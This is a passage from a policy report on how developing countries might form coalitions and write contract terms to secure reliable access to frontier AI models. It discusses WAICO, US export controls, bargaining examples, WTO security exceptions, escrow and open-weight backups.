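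The summit also produced a Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools and benchmarks for making AI secure, and a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which The Free Press Journal describes as an effort to make "foundational AI resources" affordable. A hospital in Dhaka could use the Commons to test an open-weight model before relying on it, but the Commons does not include a frontier model. The charter's phrase "foundational AI resources" is vague enough to cover anything from a dataset to the best model on the market. A negotiator could still quote it as wording from a summit that Washington and Beijing both supported, then ask for a specific amount at a specific price.

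### The G7's "trusted partners"

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, a few days after the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. At the opening dinner, several delegates asked Lutnick, the minister who had signed the order, about exempting a limited number of trusted partners. Diplomats said that the partners could be countries or companies and that no statement was expected (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*).

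Two weeks later Lutnick withdrew the order, so nobody needed an exemption. The G7 does not appear to have announced a scheme since. The idea could easily return with the next order, and the G7's advantage is that its members can talk directly to the official who decides. But no developing country is a member, and a hurried list would start with American allies. If companies could qualify, a French bank's branch in Dakar might keep its access while Senegal's treasury lost it. Developing countries should therefore ask for published criteria now, while the matter is not urgent.

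### American AI packages

The United States prefers to deal with buyers one at a time. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete AI packages assembled by groups of American companies. A package includes chips, data storage, cloud services, models, security measures and applications for uses such as health care or farming. The government can help with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. At the New Delhi summit the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan explained the aim: "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack." *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, from India's World, quotes him and also describes Pax Silica, a State Department programme on AI and supply chains for trusted partners. India joined Pax Silica in February 2026.

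This is the only American offer that comes with public finance, and a country without a data centre may find it attractive. But the president's order requires every package to comply with American export controls. A country that bought one would be no better protected from a directive like the one in June 2026, and it might lose more, because its chips, cloud services and models would all depend on the same government. A buyer should at least make sure it owns the chips and can run any open-weight model on them.

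### What members of the World AI Cooperation Organization signed

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which the Chinese premier had proposed a year earlier. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

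WAICO has two main organs. A Council takes the decisions and a Secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. The Council can also admit observers and set up working groups. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, lists three priorities:

- building capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges, so that AI technologies and services become more accessible;
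- matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encouraging joint open-source work;
- supporting the UN's work on AI.

India's World adds technical standards and interoperability between different countries' systems. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a body of mostly post-Soviet communications ministries, also lists wider access to AI among the aims. None of these accounts mentions a duty to share a model, and they use verbs such as "promote" and "encourage", similar to those in the nuclear and climate treaties that delivered little technology.

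They also do not explain how the Council votes, which a government should check in the agreement before it joins. If decisions need consensus, China can block any of them. If a majority is enough, the other members can outvote China on the organisation's programme, but that alone would not make a Chinese company release its model weights or a Chinese ministry grant an export licence.

Two days after the signing, Hárs (2026) noted in *WAICO emerges* that the agreement was not yet public. The founding governments had therefore joined before their citizens could read the terms.

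### Who joined and who stayed away

Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Together with Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica, they brought the total to 37 signatories. More than 30 of these are developing countries, including Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Malaysia, Kenya, Ethiopia and South Africa. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half of the world's land and people. By UN figures, they have about 40% of the world's population, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that share.

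By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China's legislature had become the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). A government that has signed but not yet ratified still has leverage, because Beijing wants the organisation to start work with as many members as possible.

The United States, Japan, South Korea and every EU country stayed out. So did Nigeria, Mexico, Thailand and the Philippines. India's absence matters most for a developing-country coalition. India sent only a mid-level delegation to Shanghai and is the only founding member of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, that has not joined. Hárs suggests that Pakistan's membership was one reason. Kapoor and Saad describe India as wary of depending on foreign technology but not yet able to replace it.

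### What China has offered

At the Shanghai conference, Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training opportunities over five years, which averages 1,000 a year, or about eight a year for each country. Xi also announced cooperation centres with BRICS, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), more support for using Chinese AI applications abroad, and an AI weather-warning system.

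China's most valuable contribution is the open-weight models its companies publish, and countries can use these without joining WAICO. A ministry in Abuja can download Kimi K3.1 Pro even though Nigeria is not a member. Members should therefore use WAICO to seek continued access to Chinese models, which they could lose. China's draft export controls of October 2026 would require a licence to install some models on foreign computers and could give Beijing a say over future open releases. Members could ask for an exemption from the licence, or at least for quick licensing decisions and a promise to keep publishing models. China calls the organisation an answer to developing countries' needs, so it would be awkward for Beijing to refuse.

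### Two readings of the organisation

Xi called WAICO "a major move by China to answer the call of the Global South". Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) also quotes Guterres telling the conference that AI could not be governed by a handful of countries or companies. Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of a 2023 Chinese initiative, which was polite but, as Hárs points out, not an endorsement.

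China's case has some merit. The United States cut off foreigners' access to two leading models a month before the signing, while Chinese companies were releasing strong models for free. An Asia Times commentary argues that countries used to following other people's rules should take an invitation to help write them seriously, even when it comes from Beijing. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Veronika Blablová writes that WAICO is attractive because it might offer members AI capabilities. She adds that China may seem the more predictable supplier after Washington's sudden policy changes, though she wrote that in August, before China published its own draft controls.

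Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19, writing in the same collection, sees WAICO as a way to normalise state control of information. An organisation that trains officials, sets technical standards and brings governments together can gradually change what counts as good practice. Members may then promote Chinese ideas in other, more influential forums. Hárs found no mention of human rights in the official statements about WAICO.

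Blablová expects Chinese standards to spread more through models and equipment than through documents, which seems likely. If Tanzania's hospitals build their records systems around Chinese software, switching suppliers will be expensive whatever the Council decides. Basu Chandola, an Indian researcher quoted in India's World, describes Chinese openness as openness to the spread of Chinese capabilities, since China restricts information and data at home.

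Both readings can be true, because a supplier can gain influence by meeting a real need. The American export programme aims to do the same. Joining WAICO seems to have few drawbacks for a developing country, as long as membership does not require it to adopt Chinese standards or exclude other suppliers. Membership has also brought few benefits so far. According to Blablová, WAICO mostly brings together what China was already doing with individual countries.

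### The Finnish-Norwegian call

A third group wants limits on frontier models. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published a statement on this. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release, governments to coordinate standards and report serious incidents, and UN members to consider a new institution. The institution could set standards, support verification and bring states together when models cross dangerous thresholds.

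*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission as signatories. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) put the number of countries at 21. Most are rich, but Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Moldova and Türkiye also signed. The United States and China did not sign.

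The call mentions access only briefly. Its signatories warn against widening the gap in access to AI's benefits and want countries in every region to have scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation". That could help Kenya test models, but it does not entitle Kenya to use them. The call's main value to developing countries is indirect, since an institution that had to verify what happens in data centres would make those countries' restraint more valuable. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, a Finnish minister said that the Bridgetown summit had heeded the call. It is still open for signature, so other developing countries could join and ask for model access to be included in whatever follows.

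| Forum | Who takes part | Supplier state | Power to bind | Offer so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly, Global Dialogue and Bridgetown summit | In the Assembly, all 193 UN members | Both are members, but the US opposes a strong UN role | Only through a treaty that states choose to join | Talks, a scientific panel, proposed chip pools |
| New Delhi summit | 91 countries and organisations | Both | None | Shared tools, tests and advice |
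| G7 | Seven rich countries and the EU | United States | Political only | An exemption that nobody announced |
| American export programme | US companies and individual buyers | United States | Contracts, subject to US export law | Packages with public finance |
| WAICO | 38 founding members | China | A treaty, with no known duty to supply models | Training, cooperation centres, matching of buyers and suppliers |
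| Finnish-Norwegian call | 21 countries and the European Commission | Neither | None | Help with evaluation |

No forum yet has both a member state that supplies advanced AI models and a binding duty to provide access to them. Developing countries will have to bring the two together, and their chances of doing so depend on which countries negotiate as a group.

### Many votes or a few strong members

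The obvious large bloc is the G77, which has more than 130 members and usually negotiates at the UN as "the G77 and China". That arrangement works well when the demand is for money from rich countries, but China is one of the two suppliers of advanced AI models. It could support a demand that the United States guarantee access while weakening the same demand on itself.

The members also want different things. Mottley wants governments to regulate, and Kenya and South Africa have called for mandatory testing. But the former Mongolian president Nambaryn Enkhbayar told the Shanghai conference that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning" (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). India wants investment, Malaysia wants chips, and a small island may care most about protecting its banks. A text acceptable to all of them would probably repeat the New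 Delhi declaration.

A small group could be more precise. It might include India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria, which have many users, and Malaysia, which has data centres. Suppliers would have reason to listen to this group, but it would have less claim to speak for countries such as Malawi. It could make up for that by letting any developing country join its agreement on the same terms.

Voting rules also affect whether a supplier will take part. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* describes how the United States could have built a satellite communications system alone in the 1960s but gave up some control for the prestige of an international organisation, Intelsat. Votes in Intelsat depended on each member's investment. The American company Comsat began with about 61%, and its share fell as other countries used the system more.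 Developing countries could buy satellite capacity without launching anything themselves. The Seabed Authority did not give the United States the weighted vote it wanted, and the United States stayed out.

A coalition might offer the United States a large share of the votes on budgets and technical matters in exchange for a fixed right to buy access to advanced models. Holding out for more votes would be a mistake if it left the organisation without a supplier.

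### Keeping India in the group

A coalition also has to divide what it wins. In an invented example, India, Indonesia and Kenya can obtain these concessions from a supplier, depending on who negotiates together:

| Countries negotiating together | Value of the concessions |
|---|---|
| Kenya alone | 0 |
| Indonesia alone | 1 |
| India alone | 4 |
| Indonesia and Kenya | 2 |
| India and Kenya | 5 |
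| India and Indonesia | 7 |
| All three | 9 |

If they shared the 9 equally, each would get 3, and India would do better alone. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed paying each member the average of what it adds, taken over every order in which the members could join. India adds 4 if it joins first, 6 if it follows Indonesia, 5 if it follows Kenya and 7 if it joins last. Three members can join in six orders, and India comes first in two and last in two, so:

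India's share = (4 + 4 + 6 + 5 + 7 + 7) ÷ 6 = 5.5

Indonesia gets 2.5 and Kenya 1. No country or pair could now win more by leaving the coalition, and Kenya gets something even though it could win nothing alone. In practice, India's larger share might mean more reserved capacity or hosting a shared data centre.

Even a fair division does not stop a supplier from splitting the group. Suppose the supplier loses 1 for each unit of concessions it makes. It can offer India 6 for a separate deal, which leaves Indonesia and Kenya able to win only 2. The supplier then loses 8 instead of 9, India gains 0.5, and the other two together lose 1.5.

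The members can make this less tempting by agreeing in advance to sign only contracts whose terms are also available to the others. The supplier would then have to give Indonesia and Kenya comparable terms and would save nothing by approaching India first. India would give up a possible advantage, so it would have to trust the others to do the same.

### Separate deals with companies and governments

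Something similar happened in trade talks. In 2003 Brazil, India, China and others formed a group of about 20 developing countries to oppose rich countries' farm subsidies at a WTO conference in Cancún. El Salvador left during the conference, and Colombia, Peru, Costa Rica, Guatemala and Ecuador left within weeks. All six were in trade talks with the United States or wanted them. The group remained influential in the farm talks for years because its large members stayed, and it probably could not have survived without Brazil and India.

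Frontier developers can now make such offers themselves. In late 2025 OpenAI agreed to provide a version of ChatGPT for 165,000 educators in Kazakhstan, and in February 2026 Anthropic signed a three-year memorandum with Rwanda on health, education and other public services. These deals help people sooner than a coalition could, so ministers will keep signing them.

A member's direct deal with a company harms the coalition when it is exclusive, long or secret. If Rwanda's contract lasts ten years, Rwanda has nothing left to buy when a joint order is ready, and if the price is secret, Uganda cannot ask for the same price. A coalition should let members sign direct deals of up to two years, as long as they publish the terms and keep the right to take part in a joint purchase. Companies have a reason to accept these conditions, because they might win the joint order later.

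A direct deal does not bind the supplier state, so even a government satisfied with its deal has reason to stay in a coalition negotiating with Washington.

### Regional bodies

Regional organisations already have secretariats and budgets, and their members often share languages. An East African body could test models in Swahili for several countries, or run a shared data centre. *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026) describes the New Delhi summit as a chance to formalise new kinds of cooperation among developing countries, many of which are already testing AI in public services.

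Regional organizations are less suited to bargaining with a supplier state. ASEAN decides by consensus, and seven of its eleven members have joined WAICO, while Singapore, Thailand, the Philippines and Timor-Leste have not. Two of the seven, Malaysia and Cambodia, have also promised to consult the United States before making certain digital trade agreements. The African Union is similarly divided, with 13 of its 55 members in WAICO.

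Some regional groups already include a supplier state. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes China and Russia, has issued a declaration on AI cooperation. The text, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, lists the leaders of nine members but not India's, although India belongs to the organisation. India also chaired BRICS in 2026, and AI was likely to come up at the group's September summit, according to The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026). China plans to expand WAICO through both groups, according to India's World, so India will continue to face the proposal it declined.

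### Using both suppliers

Poor countries gained a good deal from an earlier rivalry between great powers. In the 1950s India obtained one steelworks from the Soviet Union, one from West Germany and one from Britain. Each government had a reason to help, because it did not want India to rely on the others.

The same can happen with AI. In the earlier Nash example, a coalition that valued American access at 10 and had a fallback of 7 gave the supplier 2 and ended with 8. Suppose a Chinese offer raises the fallback to 8, and losing the coalition to China would cost the American side 1. The product of the gains becomes (2 − p) × p, which is largest when p = 1, so the coalition ends with 9. Half of the extra 1 comes from the coalition's better alternative and half from the supplier's fear of losing influence.

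Washington has some reason for that fear. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among models, use of Chinese models more than doubled to 25 trillion tokens in the last week of June 2026, according to figures cited by India's World. That was 78% more than use of American models. The figures show that customers can switch models quickly, although OpenRouter's customers are not typical of the whole market and Fable 5 was switched off for everyone that week.

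Developing countries can use rivalry between AI powers to get discounts, training and data centres, but it is less useful for getting a guarantee of supply, because a government that sees AI as part of a strategic contest will want to be able to cut off access.

Kazakhstan has used the rivalry more fully than most countries. It is a founding member of WAICO, signed the Finnish-Norwegian call and buys from OpenAI. Kenya and South Africa also belong to WAICO and signed the call. Hárs thinks indebted countries such as Kenya and Ethiopia had little choice about joining China's organisation, but Kenya's signature on the call suggests that it has not aligned itself only with China.

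### When a supplier punishes hedging

Hedging here means keeping ties with both suppliers in case one of them fails. Suppose Washington could impose a loss of 2 on the coalition for accepting the Chinese offer, without losing anything itself. The coalition's fallback would drop from 8 to 6, and it would give 2 and end with 8 again, so the threat alone would wipe out its gain from the rivalry.

Suppliers seem most likely to do this when the rival's equipment could expose their own secrets. Türkiye made parts for the American F-35 fighter and had ordered about 100 of them. When it received a Russian air-defence system in 2019, the United States expelled it from the F-35 programme, fearing that the system could gather data on the aircraft. India bought the same system but escaped sanctions. It had no F-35s to expose, and the United States wanted its help against China.

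The AI cases follow a similar pattern. The Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems before receiving a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world might break American export rules. A week later a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use those chips, then withdrew the statement within about a day.

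The United States does not seem to have punished any country for joining WAICO. Indonesia and Malaysia signed its founding agreement in July 2026, and in that month's forced-labour tariffs they received the same 10% rate as India, which did not join. The United States appears much less concerned about WAICO membership than about Huawei chips in data centres that also hold American chips.

A country can lower the risk by keeping the two suppliers' systems apart. Its tax office might use a hosted American model while its schools run a Chinese open-weight model on separate computers. It should be more careful with anything that lets one supplier inspect the other's hardware or weights. Small countries have to be more careful than India, since a supplier loses less by punishing them.

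The rivalry could also weaken. Xi and Trump met in Beijing in May 2026 and promoted a relationship of "strategic stability", which brought a more pragmatic approach to AI, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union competed almost everywhere but drafted the NPT together, because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. If Washington and Beijing came to feel the same way about the most capable models, they might agree to restrict both hosted access and open-weight releases, and a country that had relied on their competition would lose both.

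## Writing terms that survive a change of policy

An agreement on access is worth little if the supplier can abandon it without consequence. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), and foreign customers lost access to the company's two newest models the same evening. Developing countries usually find it much harder to take back what they have given, such as a mining concession once the investor has started to dig, or data once a developer has trained a model on it.

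### The commitment problem

Economists speak of a commitment problem when one party has to deliver first and the other cannot make a believable promise to deliver later. Suppose the coalition in the earlier Nash example gets access worth 10 over four years, gives 2 in return and has a fallback of 7. If it gives everything at the start and the supplier ends access after one year, the coalition gets a quarter of the access and three-quarters of the fallback:

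10 × ¼ + 7 × ¾ − 2 = 5.75

It would have done better without an agreement. If it had given 0.5 a year, it could have stopped after the first year and ended with 7.25.

The supplier loses too, because a coalition that expects an interruption offers less. Suppose both sides think there is a one-in-four chance that access will end as soon as the coalition has paid. Access is then worth 9.25 to the coalition on average and costs the supplier 0.75. The coalition pays 1.5 instead of 2 and ends with 7.75 instead of 8, while the supplier's gain falls from 1 to 0.75.

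A supplier state that could bind itself would therefore get a better price and might also keep more customers. *Sovereign by necessity* notes that the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Negotiators can use this history to argue that weak guarantees push customers towards a rival.

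### Which models, how soon and at what price

An agreement that lists models by name will be out of date within months. A threshold based on training computation lasts a little longer. The American framework of January 2025, for instance, controlled closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Sovereign by necessity* reports that better methods halve the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months. Two years after an agreement with that threshold was signed, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model with an eighth of the computation, and the new model would not be covered.

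A contract is safer if it covers every general-purpose model that the developer sells in its home country, and any successors to those models. The developer gives up little by agreeing to this, since it wants to sell those models anyway. This wording doesn't help when a developer gives its best model only to selected organisations, so the contract also needs to reserve a share of places in such releases for developing countries.

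The coalition should set a maximum delay between a model's release at home and its members' access to it. In early December 2026 the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the closed ones, so a right to closed models after 90 days would be worth almost nothing. A 30-day limit would give the developer time to test a model in the members' languages, though the developer would have to find chips for the coalition soon after launch, when demand is high. The limit does not help if the supplier state also delays the release at home. That could easily happen, because an executive order of June 2026 created a standing process for the government to review frontier models before release.

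The simplest pricing rule is a fixed fraction of the developer's list price in its home market. This prevents discrimination against the coalition but not a price rise for all customers. Tying the price to an index of several developers' prices would protect the coalition if only one of them charged more. However, developers charge by the token, and a new model may use twice as many tokens for the same job, so the index should measure the cost of a fixed set of tasks, such as answering 1,000 letters to a tax office. Someone would have to run the tasks every few months and keep some secret so that developers could not tune their models to do them cheaply.

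### Notice and reasons before a suspension

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complains that the June letter gave no specific details of the security concern. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States has neither a trusted, standard process for judging the security risks of frontier models nor proportionate remedies for the problems it finds. As a result, a dispute over one jailbreak shut down two models worldwide for 18 days.

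The grounds for ending the suspension were no clearer. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. A foreign government could not check whether a model met that test, or help it to do so. Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026) similarly complains that American chip controls give a country in a lower tier no right to an explanation, no appeal and no international forum in which to contest its place.

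*Sovereign by necessity* recommends that dependent states ask for published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions and remedies, as they do for supplies of energy and defence equipment. But if a supplier must always give 30 days' notice before restricting access, someone using a model to break into banks has another 30 days to do it. The agreement could let the supplier block a single dangerous function or suspect account immediately, but require notice before it cuts off a country.

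Governments will sometimes refuse to give their reasons for a suspension because those reasons are secret. An expert whom both sides trust could read them and report only whether they justify a suspension that broad. A government could still ignore the procedure, so the agreement also has to set serious consequences for a breach.

### How WTO panels have read the security exception

Most trade agreements let a state set aside its promises to protect its essential security. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled on this exception for the first time, in a case that Ukraine brought against Russia for blocking goods in transit. Russia argued that it alone could decide when the exception applied. The panel disagreed and set out a test:

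1. The panel decides for itself whether a war or "other emergency in international relations" exists. Ordinary political or economic differences are not enough.
2. The state must name its security interests in good faith, and its measures must be a plausible way to protect them.
3. The state itself then decides whether the measures are necessary.

Russia won because the conflict in Ukraine was plainly an emergency. The United States lost when it used the same exception to defend its steel and aluminium duties. In the case brought by China, the panel found no such emergency and recommended that the United States bring the duties into line with the rules (WTO, 2022). Four panels have rejected the American defence, according to CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*. The duties stayed because the United States appealed to the WTO's appeals court, which cannot rule while the United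 States blocks the appointment of its judges.

Under the 2019 test, it would be hard to show that an emergency with Kenya justified cutting Kenyans off from Fable 5. But the WTO services agreement also has an exception for services that supply a military establishment, and Lutnick's letter relied on controls against military-intelligence users.

A case about AI would probably fail before it reached the exception. Adlung (2014), in *Export Policies and the General Agreement on Trade in Services*, explains that the services agreement has no equivalent of the general ban on export restrictions for goods. Its rule against discrimination protects foreign suppliers but not foreign customers, so Washington could let Indians use a model and refuse Pakistanis without breaking it. A new treaty would have to create the duty to supply.

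The United States would then insist on a security exception that no tribunal could review. Its *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (March 2026) asked WTO members to agree to read the existing security exceptions this way, including the one for services. Under the proposal, a panel would only note that a state had invoked the exception. International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) quotes the American view that litigating such matters is "futile".

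The same article describes an earlier American idea that is more useful to a coalition. In December 2024 the Biden administration suggested that a country hurt by a security measure should bring a "non-violation" claim, which lets it seek compensation for a lost benefit without proving that anyone broke a rule. It is unclear whether the Trump administration agrees. A coalition could accept that Washington alone judges its own security, since it could hardly win a lawsuit challenging that judgment, and ask instead for compensation in every case.

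### Giving in instalments and getting compensation

Coalition members can deliver some concessions one year at a time, such as inspecting data centres, looking for smuggled chips or supplying new farm data. If the supplier withdraws after the first instalment, the coalition has lost only that instalment. Mining rights are harder to divide, so a coalition should avoid offering them in exchange for hosted access. The supplier will offer less for concessions that can lapse, just as the coalition will offer less for access that can stop.

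The coalition has to negotiate compensation separately with the developer and the supplier state. Most commercial contracts excuse a party that cannot perform because of events outside its control, and a developer will argue that this covers a government order. The coalition should ask that export orders not count as an excuse. The developer will raise its price to cover the risk, but it can lobby its own government and can judge better than Malawi how likely an order is.

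The two sides can send disputes to arbitrators in a third country. Courts in more than 170 countries enforce arbitrators' decisions under the New York Convention of 1958, so a developer with assets abroad cannot easily ignore one. Collecting money from a state is much harder because foreign courts usually cannot seize its property, so the coalition's practical remedy against the supplier state is to withdraw its own concessions.

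### Supply guarantees and export law

A coalition needs another way to get a model, because compensation does not keep a hospital's software running. An American export order could block several of the obvious options.

| Guarantee | What it costs | What an American order could do |
|---|---|---|
| A second supplier, in China | Another contract and some duplicate work | Little, but Beijing has its own controls |
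| Prepaid capacity | Money paid in advance | Stop the service at once |
| Hosting in a third country | A secure data centre | Stop updates, and the service too if the operator obeys or the developer holds the off switch |
| Weights held in escrow | Storage, guards and idle chips | Forbid the holder to release them |
| Open weights already downloaded | Chips and engineers | Little at first, but it can block replacement chips |

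*Sovereign by necessity* recommends using at least two suppliers, preferably under the jurisdiction of different countries, with an open-weight model as a fallback. It notes that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 also tells American national-security agencies to use diverse suppliers. The US government would therefore have little reason to call the same precaution unfriendly when Ghana takes it. Having two suppliers gives no protection if both suppliers' governments restrict access to their best models.

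Paying for capacity in advance protects a country against shortages and price rises, but it leaves the country worse off if exports are banned, because the developer already has the money. A coalition should therefore put the money in an account from which the developer draws as it provides the service.

Hosting in a third country became harder on 19 November 2026, when a new American chip rule took effect. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to prevent the use of remote computing in third countries to get round existing controls. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, so an American cloud company could bring chips to Johor more easily than a coalition could, but it would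 also obey an American order to stop.

A data centre also needs a licence if it provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, and the rule still applies if the chips' use changes after they arrive. A coalition should therefore not let a Chinese developer run a large service on its American chips. Ministries that download a Chinese model and run it themselves do not appear to be providing computing power to a Chinese company.

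**Escrow** means that a neutral party holds an asset and releases it when an agreed event occurs. A foreign bank or public agency could hold a model's weights and release them if the developer stopped serving the coalition, much as the nuclear fuel bank does with uranium. The same November rule removed the standing export category for model weights, but Commerce can still impose a licence requirement by letter, and the June letter covered re-exports and transfers as well as exports. A similar letter that stopped the developer from serving the coalition would therefore also make it illegal under American law to release the weights. A holder that defied the order could lose access to American technology.

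In the long run, hardware might prevent suppliers from withdrawing access when their policies change. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes devices that would be attached to AI chips and block a new model from running until its developer had shared it with other agreed parties. The other states could run their copies privately on their own devices, and nobody could take the copies back. Supplier states would have to accept those devices on their own developers' chips, which is a large concession to make for a country like Malawi.

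**Open-weight backup** is the most dependable of the five. American export rules exempt software that its owner has already distributed widely, as the Harvard Law Review notes. A coalition could therefore ask a developer to publish an older model now, which would be safer than a promise to release a newer one from escrow later.

The backup must consist of files on local computers, because a download site can close as quickly as an API. In July 2026, Washington was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. The ministry also needs the chips in advance. The developer of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, recommends running it on at least 64 chips, which would cost about $1.9 million at $30,000 each.

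A change in American law could affect the other guarantees. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, compares the House and Senate versions of the bill. The House version appears broad enough to cover any foreigner's use of a hosted model. The Senate version covers only rented computing infrastructure, and only for customers in a few places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Developing countries have good reason to lobby for the Senate's definitions.

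### What suppliers will ask for

Suppliers will also have conditions, most of them for sensible reasons. Just Security describes how a user in a restricted country could get controlled information, such as code for guiding a missile, from a hosted model without seeing its weights. A negotiator should expect five requests.

- **User checks.** The developer will want to know who uses the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) expects the bill on remote access to require more checks of this kind from cloud companies.
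- **Logging.** Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks and stop attacks.
- **Secure facilities.** Anyone who hosts the weights will have to guard them. In 2024, Belfield wrote that no company yet met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A regional data centre might therefore face a standard that the developers themselves had only recently met, if they had met it at all.
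- **No distillation.** Developers' terms usually forbid this already. A university that trains a small Hausa model on some of the answers could break the rule, so the coalition should ask for an exemption.
- **No transfer to third parties.** This stops a ministry from reselling access. Read strictly, it could also stop a ministry from offering citizens a chatbot that runs on the model.

Export law can add to these duties. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that companies may have to control automatic requests from their own software and use by foreign employees. A Kenyan hospital, for example, might have to deny a Sudanese doctor a tool that the doctor's colleagues can use.

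Small governments would struggle with this paperwork. If each of twenty countries needed five people, at $60,000 a year each, to check users, keep logs and report incidents, the total would be $6 million a year. A joint office with 30 staff, plus one contact person in each country, would cost $3 million at the same salary. It would also give the developer a single place to call when something goes wrong.

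Logs also create a serious risk of surveillance. They could reveal a finance ministry's plans for a debt negotiation or a prosecutor's evidence against a foreign company. A 2018 US law lets American authorities require American cloud companies to hand over data they control, even data stored abroad. *Sovereign by necessity* cites the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who found that states at the centre of a network can watch its traffic as well as cut it off. Members' own governments could also abuse the logs, for example to find out which teacher asked about a banned book.

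The joint office could reduce these risks by identifying each user to the developer only by a number and keeping the names itself. It could store the logs in the region and open them only after an incident, with the consent of a second official. The developer's safeguards would still have to scan each request as it arrived, so a ministry should keep its most sensitive work on an open-weight model under its own control.

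### A term sheet for twenty countries

The buyers are the ten small and ten medium-sized countries from the earlier example, whose joint order would cost $240 million a year at list prices. An American developer provides half of the service, and a Chinese developer and a regional operator of open-weight models provide a quarter each. All figures are invented. The supplier states sign only a short treaty, which covers concessions, suspension of a country and the security exception. Commercial contracts contain the other terms.

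| Term | What the parties agree |
|---|---|
| Fees | $60 million a year to the American developer and $30 million each to the other two |
| Length | Three years, with the same price formula on renewal |
| Models | All general-purpose models each developer sells at home, their successors, and a tenth of the places in any restricted release |
| Delay | At most 30 days after release at home |
| Price | Half the home list price; the cost of a fixed set of tasks may rise by at most 10% a year |
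| Payment | Monthly, after delivery; the joint office holds back $15 million of the American developer's first-year fees in a third country as security |
| Members' concessions | Inspection of large data centres and checks for smuggled chips, one year at a time; they lapse if the supplier state stops access for more than 30 days |
| Suspension | At once for a suspect account; 24 hours' notice for an institution; 30 days' notice and written reasons for a country |
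| Security exception | The supplier state alone judges its security and may then skip the notice, but compensation is still due |
| Compensation | After a government order, one day's fee for each day without access, up to 90 days; after a developer's own breach, the full cost of a replacement |
| Backup | The operator installs the best suitable open-weight model within 30 days of its release, and ministries work on it for one day each quarter |
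| Supplier's security | The office checks users and keeps logs for 30 days; no resale; no distillation except for small local-language models |
| Disputes | Three arbitrators in a third country decide within 60 days |

### A sudden export ban

Suppose Washington bars all foreigners from the American developer's models for 18 days. The coalition stops paying that developer, which saves about $164,000 a day, and collects the same amount in compensation from the money it held back. The developer loses about $3 million in fees and another $3 million in compensation. If it expected such a ban once every four years, it would have to raise its annual price by about $0.7 million, or little more than 1%, to cover the compensation.

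The coalition loses half of its service. The Chinese developer and the regional operator can take over only as much work as their spare chips allow, so the joint office has to put hospitals and electricity companies ahead of clerks. Cyber defenders are worst off, because open-weight models trail by about six months in cybersecurity. The compensation does little for a hospital if attackers break into its systems during those 18 days.

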